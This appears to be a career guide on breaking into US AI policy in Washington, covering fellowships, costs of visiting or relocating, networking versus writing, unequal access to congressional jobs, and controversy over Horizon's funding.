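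A fellowship lets someone secure a job before moving to Washington. Horizon trains its fellows remotely from January to March, brings them to Washington for a weekend, then introduces them to possible hosts. Binghamton University lists Horizon's base salaries as $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus up to $3,000 for relocation. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. Places are scarce, and in Congress they also depend on party. TechCongress sought up to 20 fellows for January 2026, half for Democratic offices and half for Republican ones, according to WISP's *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

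Studying for a degree in the Washington area allows the longest stay there before a first job. *Which Way Is the Senate?* (2019), from the Schar School, a policy school near Washington, lists faculty, alumni and proximity to the city among the school's students' advantages, but advises them to start their search with an internship in mind.

| Option | Cost or pay | Duration | Access gained | Who can use it |
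|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote conversations | Almost free | 15–30 minutes each | Individual advice, names, some openings | Anyone |
| One-week visit | About $900–$2,300 | 5–7 days | In-person chats and a few events | Anyone who can travel and take the week off |
| Horizon workshop | Organisers pay travel and lodging | 3 days | Practitioners, hiring managers and peers | Selected applicants; no policy experience needed |
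| Internship | Varies; $18 an hour at TechCongress | Usually a summer or term | Daily contact with one office, and references | Mostly students and recent graduates |
| Horizon Fellowship | Pays $78,000 to over $190,000 a year | 6–12 months, renewable once | A full-time policy job, training and introductions | Selected applicants who can work in the US |
| Degree in the city | Tuition and living costs | Often 2 years for a master's | Faculty, alumni and term-time internships | Admitted students, including many from abroad |
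| Moving without a job | About $9,400–$13,400 for 3 months | Open-ended | Events, repeat meetings, short-notice interviews | People with savings and the right to work |

### A budget for a visit and a three-month search

Housing makes up most of the cost of a long stay. Airtasker's *Ultimate Guide to Moving to Washington DC* puts monthly rent at $1,699 to $3,029. This range is only a rough estimate because Airtasker is a marketplace for movers and other workers. A room in a shared house may cost less. The other figures in this budget are assumptions that readers should replace with their own.

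| | One-week visit | Three-month search |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | $0 with a host, $1,400 in a hotel at $200 a night | $5,097–$9,087 |
| Food, local transport and other daily costs | $420 | $3,600 |
| Travel or moving | $350 | $500 |
| Coffee for two, at $10 a time | $100 (10 meetings) | $250 (25 meetings) |
| **Total** | **$870–$2,270** | **$9,447–$13,437** |

If a visitor has ten meetings in the week, each costs $87 to $227 more than a free video call. That may be worth paying to meet someone who hires in the right field, but not to ask a stranger basic questions. A newcomer should therefore hold the first few conversations remotely and book the trip once several people have agreed to meet.

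Local groups can make a visit cheaper. *How EA DC can help you get the most out of visiting* (Masley, 2025) describes what the city's effective altruism network offers visitors. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.) The network arranges introductions and video calls before the trip, helps people find shared offices, and runs a monthly meetup on AI. Some members have rooms to sublet or sometimes lend for free. University alumni groups can provide some of the same help.

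An internship can cover part of the cost of the three-month search. TechCongress' *Programs Intern Paid 2026* offers $18 an hour for 20 to 40 hours a week. Over 13 weeks, full-time work pays $9,360 before tax, roughly the bottom of the budget, but leaves little time to look for a job. Half-time work pays $4,680, which leaves between $4,767 and $8,757 to come from savings. A landlord may also want a month's rent as a deposit. At Airtasker's estimate for living comfortably, about $6,000 a month, three months would cost $18,000.

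The cheapest three-month search costs as much as four separate weeks in a hotel. Someone who can work from home may get more from two visits a few months apart, since they can see the most helpful people again on the second.

### When moving first is a poor bet

Moving without a job is risky for anyone who can't afford a long search. The congressional job-seeker found work in three months but had set a six-month deadline, and their parents' support let them turn down other jobs. At the budget's lower figures, a six-month search would cost over $18,000. People without that money can apply for internships and fellowships from home, or ask the Accelerator for funding.

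Immigration status can rule out a move to Washington. According to 80,000 Hours, most federal roles require US citizenship, but many think tanks accept non-citizens and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents (green card holders). Rutgers says Horizon accepts only fellows who have the right to work in the US and will live in or near Washington during their placement. For the 2025 cohort, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* listed citizens, green card holders and students on OPT, which lets foreign students work temporarily in their field. The Accelerator can't sponsor visas either, but it considers exceptional international candidates for paths such as graduate school or remote research. For someone without the right to work in the US, a degree or a remote research job is a more realistic start than moving to Washington for work.

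Some AI policy jobs are also better sought outside Washington, DC. 80,000 Hours considers state roles less competitive than federal ones and names California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington State as the most promising. Someone aiming for the California legislature should spend their money for visiting or moving on Sacramento, and someone who wants to join a company should first find out where its policy team works. Columbia University's *Congressional Internships FAQ* points out that members of Congress take interns in their home-state offices as well as on Capitol Hill, so a career in Congress can also begin outside Washington.

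### Timing a move in 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce since 2025 have made it riskier to move to Washington in the hope of getting an agency job. They have also put experienced people on the job market, some of whom will want the same think tank and congressional jobs as newcomers. For example, many of the strangers who asked Sam Anschell for career advice had lost jobs in international development. It is hard to say how much this has increased competition in AI policy. Former officials have contacts and references that newcomers lack, but someone who can explain how AI systems work may still stand out.

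Congress is about to hire heavily. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The majority party employs most committee staff, so Democratic committee offices will grow and Republican ones will shrink. New members of both parties must also staff whole offices. Most newcomers won't get the committee jobs, but current staffers who move into them will leave vacancies in members' personal offices, and some of those will be junior positions.

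Party control has affected congressional job openings before. Hughes told Roll Call in 2011 that Republican job-seekers had taken internships while Democrats controlled both chambers, and that some Democratic graduates were doing the same after power shifted. A Republican newcomer in early 2027 may face a similar choice and compete with staffers who have just lost committee jobs. A Democrat who has already interned in Congress has good reason to write to former colleagues in December instead of waiting until spring. For someone with no experience in Congress, applying for an internship is more likely to help than a rushed move in January.

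Deadlines for summer internships in Congress mostly fall between February and April. In 2026, Horizon closed applications for the Accelerator and workshop on June 21 and for the fellowship on August 30. A newcomer starting in December 2026 has missed all three Horizon deadlines, but if Horizon keeps the same schedule, applications for the next Accelerator will open in late May 2027.

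## Objections about written work, unequal access and closed networks

Some people in the field think a newcomer who has just missed a round of deadlines would benefit more from spending the next few months writing than meeting people. Other critics argue that hiring through contacts shuts out people who have none, and that a field which recruits through a few connected organisations may become uniform or lose the public's trust.

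### The case for writing

Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, calls written output "in some sense the currency of AI policy" and of careers in it. Miles Brundage was then a manager at OpenAI, and his advice is mainly about policy research, where papers and memos are the product. No formal credential would assure him that an applicant would add value, so he gives a lot of weight to written work and to interviews that test for things a CV doesn't show, such as how someone collaborates.

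People outside research make similar claims. Rich Danker, an adviser at the federal agency that regulates derivatives markets, considers expertise an applicant's biggest selling point. In *How to Get a Public Policy Job in DC*, he recommends pitching opinion articles to newspapers and websites, which tend to like publishing little-known young people. The TechCongress intern who praised relationships also warned engineers against waiting for the "perfect moment" to start writing, because people learn the field's language by writing rough early memos.

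This may be especially true of AI. Neil Chilson, who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service in May 2026 that the technology changes so quickly that nobody stays an expert for long, and that many people have broad opinions about AI without having studied any part of it closely. A newcomer who does serious work on a topic nobody else has covered has little competition. For example, another essay on whether Congress should regulate advanced AI will probably go unnoticed, but a careful comparison of how ten agencies test the AI software they buy could circulate widely. Brundage also recommends having a niche, and had the impression in 2024 that there were too many junior AI policy researchers for the available jobs.

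But much of the work in Washington is invisible to outsiders. As Brundage points out, many policy documents list no authors, or name a politician but not the staff who helped. A staffer might spend months improving three paragraphs of a bill, and only the people who worked on it with them will know. Employers understand this and look beyond an applicant's public profile, but they then rely more on colleagues who saw the work.

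Writing also often helps because of who reads it. Chilson says congressional staff follow the public conversation and sometimes invite people in. Some influential documents never become public. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes a proposal to license advanced AI that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed to members of a network of policy groups in April 2023. Alstott said about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Someone without his contacts could have written the same proposal but had nobody to send it to.

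Contacts can also improve written work. Brundage finds many AI policy papers unhelpful because they come too early, when they are too abstract to act on, or after the decision has been made. A newcomer who has talked to three committee staffers has a better idea of what the staffers need to know and when. The newcomer can then send each staffer the finished memo, which is a much better reason to write again than just checking in.

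### What counts for each employer

The best writing sample depends on the employer. For Congress, Gordon considers a strong letter to a constituent more useful than a 10-page research paper. Nearly every policy employer values a memo that clearly explains a complex issue and presents options, so a memo is a sensible first sample for someone who hasn't chosen an employer. Newcomers who don't get to write one at work can do so in their own time.

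| Employer | Most useful written work | What a contact can add | Value of public writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional office | Constituent letter or short memo | News of openings, and a colleague's word | Moderate; strong opinions can count against an applicant |
| Think tank | Policy brief or blog post | Which topics the team needs | High; often a condition of entry |
| Federal agency | Application that addresses the stated criteria | Explanation of the office's work, or a former supervisor's assessment | Moderate; can be evidence of expertise |
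| Company policy team | Clear analysis that connects AI systems to policy | What the team is working on | High for research jobs, less clear for others |

It also makes sense to publish before taking some of these jobs. Brundage warns that people in companies and government find it harder to publish their own ideas, because readers may mistake them for the employer's official position. A student or software engineer may be freer to write about AI policy now than later in their career.

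### People who entered through writing

Dean Ball is the obvious example of someone whose public writing led to a government post. He set out his views on AI policy in a newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. But he had also worked at the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution, two established think tanks. Through those jobs he had gained colleagues and learned how policy organisations work, so a newcomer who only writes a newsletter shouldn't expect the same result.

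Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, says Thomas Hochman started working on AI and energy policy at the Foundation for American Innovation straight after college and soon had a large influence. Zwetsloot asked Chilson whether this meant credentials no longer matter in the field. Chilson thought this was true of the public debate, but said credentials and experience still help people gain access once debate turns into policy, though perhaps less than before. Chilson's own combination of computer science and law created opportunities because it was unusual at the time.

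Both cases come from people who succeeded, and nobody counts the newsletters or coffee chats that didn't lead to a job.

### Whether to be visible online

Older advice for people entering US policy often recommended keeping a low profile online, since a careless post can damage a reputation or delay a security clearance. Current guides instead tell people to become known. Brundage calls social media a great way to get "discovered" and receive feedback, but warns that it gives a distorted picture of the field and makes it look more polarised than it is.

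Whether to publish depends on the job. Think tanks want people who can contribute to public debate. Congressional staffers speak for a member of Congress, and an office may worry that a new hire's old posts will embarrass the member. Danker thinks people with a political identity as well as expertise tend to get the more meaningful jobs, because elected and appointed officials do the hiring. But an article that helps with one party may rule out jobs with the other.

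A newcomer who hasn't chosen between these employers can publish work that is useful to both parties and avoid attacks on people. Explaining how a chip export rule works will rarely cause trouble, but a thread mocking the senator who wrote it might, even if every criticism is correct. Brundage suggests book reviews, conference summaries and comments on recent papers, which don't need a big new insight.

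### How hiring through contacts can exclude people

Suppose a congressional office receives 200 applications for one job and will interview five people. If staff put forward four applicants they know, the other 196 compete for the one remaining interview, and each has about a 0.5 percent chance of getting it. Even if the office then judged all five interviewees fairly, the process as a whole could still be very unfair.

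This matters more when the people making recommendations have similar backgrounds. James R. Jones, a sociologist at Rutgers University–Newark and former congressional intern, found in 2015 that people of colour held 7 percent of senior Senate staff jobs, though they made up more than a third of the US population. He discusses the finding in Roll Call's *Is Congress still ‘The Last Plantation’?* (2024), an interview about his book on race in Congress. In *Racism and Inequality in Congress* (2022), Jones explains that members and staff themselves used the nickname "the last plantation" for an institution exempt from policies it makes for others, including federal workplace laws.

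The 7 percent figure is more than a decade old and doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from contacts. Low pay, unpaid internships, discrimination and differences in who applies could also contribute. Other parts of Jones's research bear more directly on hiring. According to a review of the book in The Emancipator (2024), senior Black staffers saw an all-white group of finalists as the result of a narrow search through social networks and nepotism, and they often made those in charge of hiring search more widely. Jones also compares the offices of Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris when both were senators for California, a diverse state. One had an extremely white staff, while the other's was more representative. A comparison of two offices can't prove much, but it suggests that an office's own choices matter.

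Since internships are the usual way into Congress, their cost affects who can build a network there. A student whose parents can cover a summer's rent in Washington can accept an unpaid internship, while one who needs wages may have to stay home and work. Congress now gives every office money it can use to pay interns, but Jones and colleagues found that in 2019 this money went overwhelmingly to white students and students from elite schools. Pay helps students afford an internship once they have an offer, but it does little for those whom offices never consider.

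Pay is still low after the internship. A Republican Senate staffer told Jones that people who want to rise in Washington need to get experience in Congress fairly young because the salaries are so low. This makes entry harder for someone changing careers at 35 with children and a mortgage.

Informational interviews don't automatically fix unequal access. If contacts in Washington reply less often to women and minorities, as university faculty did in the experiment that Gallen and Wasserman cite, newcomers from those groups will get fewer interviews from the same number of emails.

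### Whether training and funding widen access

Defenders of the career guides can reply that people with well-connected parents already know how a coffee chat works, so publishing the unwritten rules mostly helps everyone else. Paid fellowships go further, because they give people who may have neither savings nor contacts an income and introductions.

Zwetsloot had seen the problem while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew a great deal about AI but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Horizon's fellowship requires no policy experience.

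The pay is also enough to live on. In 2023, most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows earned $70,000. Both have since risen. Zwetsloot wanted salaries high enough that they wouldn't stop people from taking part, but not so high that they attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

Fellowships seem to lead to jobs. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or about 27 percent, had become full-time congressional staffers. Binghamton University reports that over 90 percent of Horizon alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, gives a figure of 100 percent for fellows who had finished the program by the time it was written. The TechCongress figure is lower partly because it counts only jobs in Congress.

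But these figures cover people who had already won a competitive place. They don't show how many fellows lacked contacts beforehand, came from poorer families or would have found a policy job anyway. A programme could have a perfect record by choosing only people who would have succeeded without it.

Better evidence would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with similar people who narrowly missed one, and would report both groups' backgrounds. A programme with more good finalists than places could choose some of them by lottery. The closest existing evidence comes from outside policy, in the South African trial where LinkedIn training raised employment among young job-seekers. It gives some reason to think that teaching people to use professional networks can help those who start with few advantages.

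Jones's own two congressional internships suggest that the quality of support matters as well. The first was with a Black lawmaker, through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. The foundation provided professional development, and the office mentored him. He applied for the second independently, got little guidance and felt invisible. During that internship he relied on a community of other Black staffers, so contacts can also help people whom an institution neglects.

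Offices could do more than any individual newcomer to make hiring fairer. Jones mainly recommends that Congress publish data on whom it hires. Senate Democrats have published the racial composition of their staff since 2017, but as of 2024 Senate Republicans had no equivalent and no rule required one. Another proposal would require offices to interview at least one person of colour for a job, though Jones notes that this doesn't guarantee any change. Until such measures spread, Brundage's advice to "just apply" is worth taking seriously for newcomers without contacts. Brundage has the impression that people from underrepresented backgrounds tend to underestimate which jobs they qualify for.

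### The dispute over Horizon's funding

Fellowships that open a closed field can create another network around their funders. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation funded the fellows through Horizon, whose fellowship it had helped create. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists the original grant as $2,869,940.

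Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would shift attention from current harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, to speculative, long-term dangers. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Some people in this network favoured licences for advanced AI, which critics thought would protect the leading companies from competition.

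Some parts of that argument are weaker than others. Open Philanthropy said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and did not give Open Philanthropy a stake in the company. It also said that rules for the most advanced models would burden large developers more than small ones. One of Anthropic's co-founders had publicly opposed licensing. Several offices said the fellows worked under senior staff, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Working in an office gives a fellow access, but it doesn't prove that they changed a bill to suit a funder.

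Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found an August 2022 document, from before Horizon became independent, that said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. An applicant who read it could reasonably have concluded that sharing the funder's concerns would help.

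Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in describing the influence as "covert". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, more reasonably demanded that fellows fully disclose where they come from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted to bar fellows from working on issues in which their funder has an interest. If the funder cares about AI policy, that rule could exclude most of the work fellows join to do. Disclosure would let offices keep the fellows' expertise and judge their advice for themselves.

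Other programmes have the same problem. A later Politico story, reposted on belfry.rip, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These companies have a more direct financial interest in AI law than a foundation does. Supporters and critics of Horizon broadly agree that outside fellows fill a gap because Congress employs too few people who understand technology. If the fellows left, offices might depend more on lobbyists.

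### What has happened since

Much of the criticism now comes from the right. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI staff recruited through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets outside organisations pay people who work in government. Cruz argued that these staff might serve their organisations' funders instead of the public.

In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon replied that host organisations decide what fellows do, and that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. By then Horizon had placed nine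 fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The party balance shows that Horizon isn't simply an arm of one party, but fellows in both parties' offices could still share a view of AI. According to a source close to Horizon, fellows' opinions vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against overly burdensome regulation. A survey of fellows and rejected applicants would be better evidence than either side's examples.

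Horizon's funding has broadened since the first grant, though less than the number of donors suggests. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors, so the filings don't show who originally gave it. Zwetsloot says Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. That protects Horizon from explicit instructions, but donors can also influence a field by supporting people who already agree with them.

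Some of the financial ties have changed. Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) nevertheless raised similar concerns in April about Benjamin Buchanan, who had left CSET for the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of CSET's work, but the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said the Trump administration had used the same law to hire AI experts.

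Chilson describes another way the field could become uniform without any funder intending it. Engineers who are optimistic about technology tend to build products, while those who worry about it are more likely to enter policy. Universities have also trained more technology policy specialists for the left than for the right, although demand on the right has grown. Chilson thinks Horizon helps with one consequence, which is that engineers often expect laws to work as predictably as code.

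Before accepting a fellowship, newcomers can ask who pays the salary, whether the host will disclose it, and what happens if a bill affects the funder. They can also use some of their coffee chats to test their views. Someone who has met ten people worried about catastrophic risks should talk to a civil rights lawyer who works on biased hiring software, and to a free-market economist who thinks most AI rules do more harm than good.
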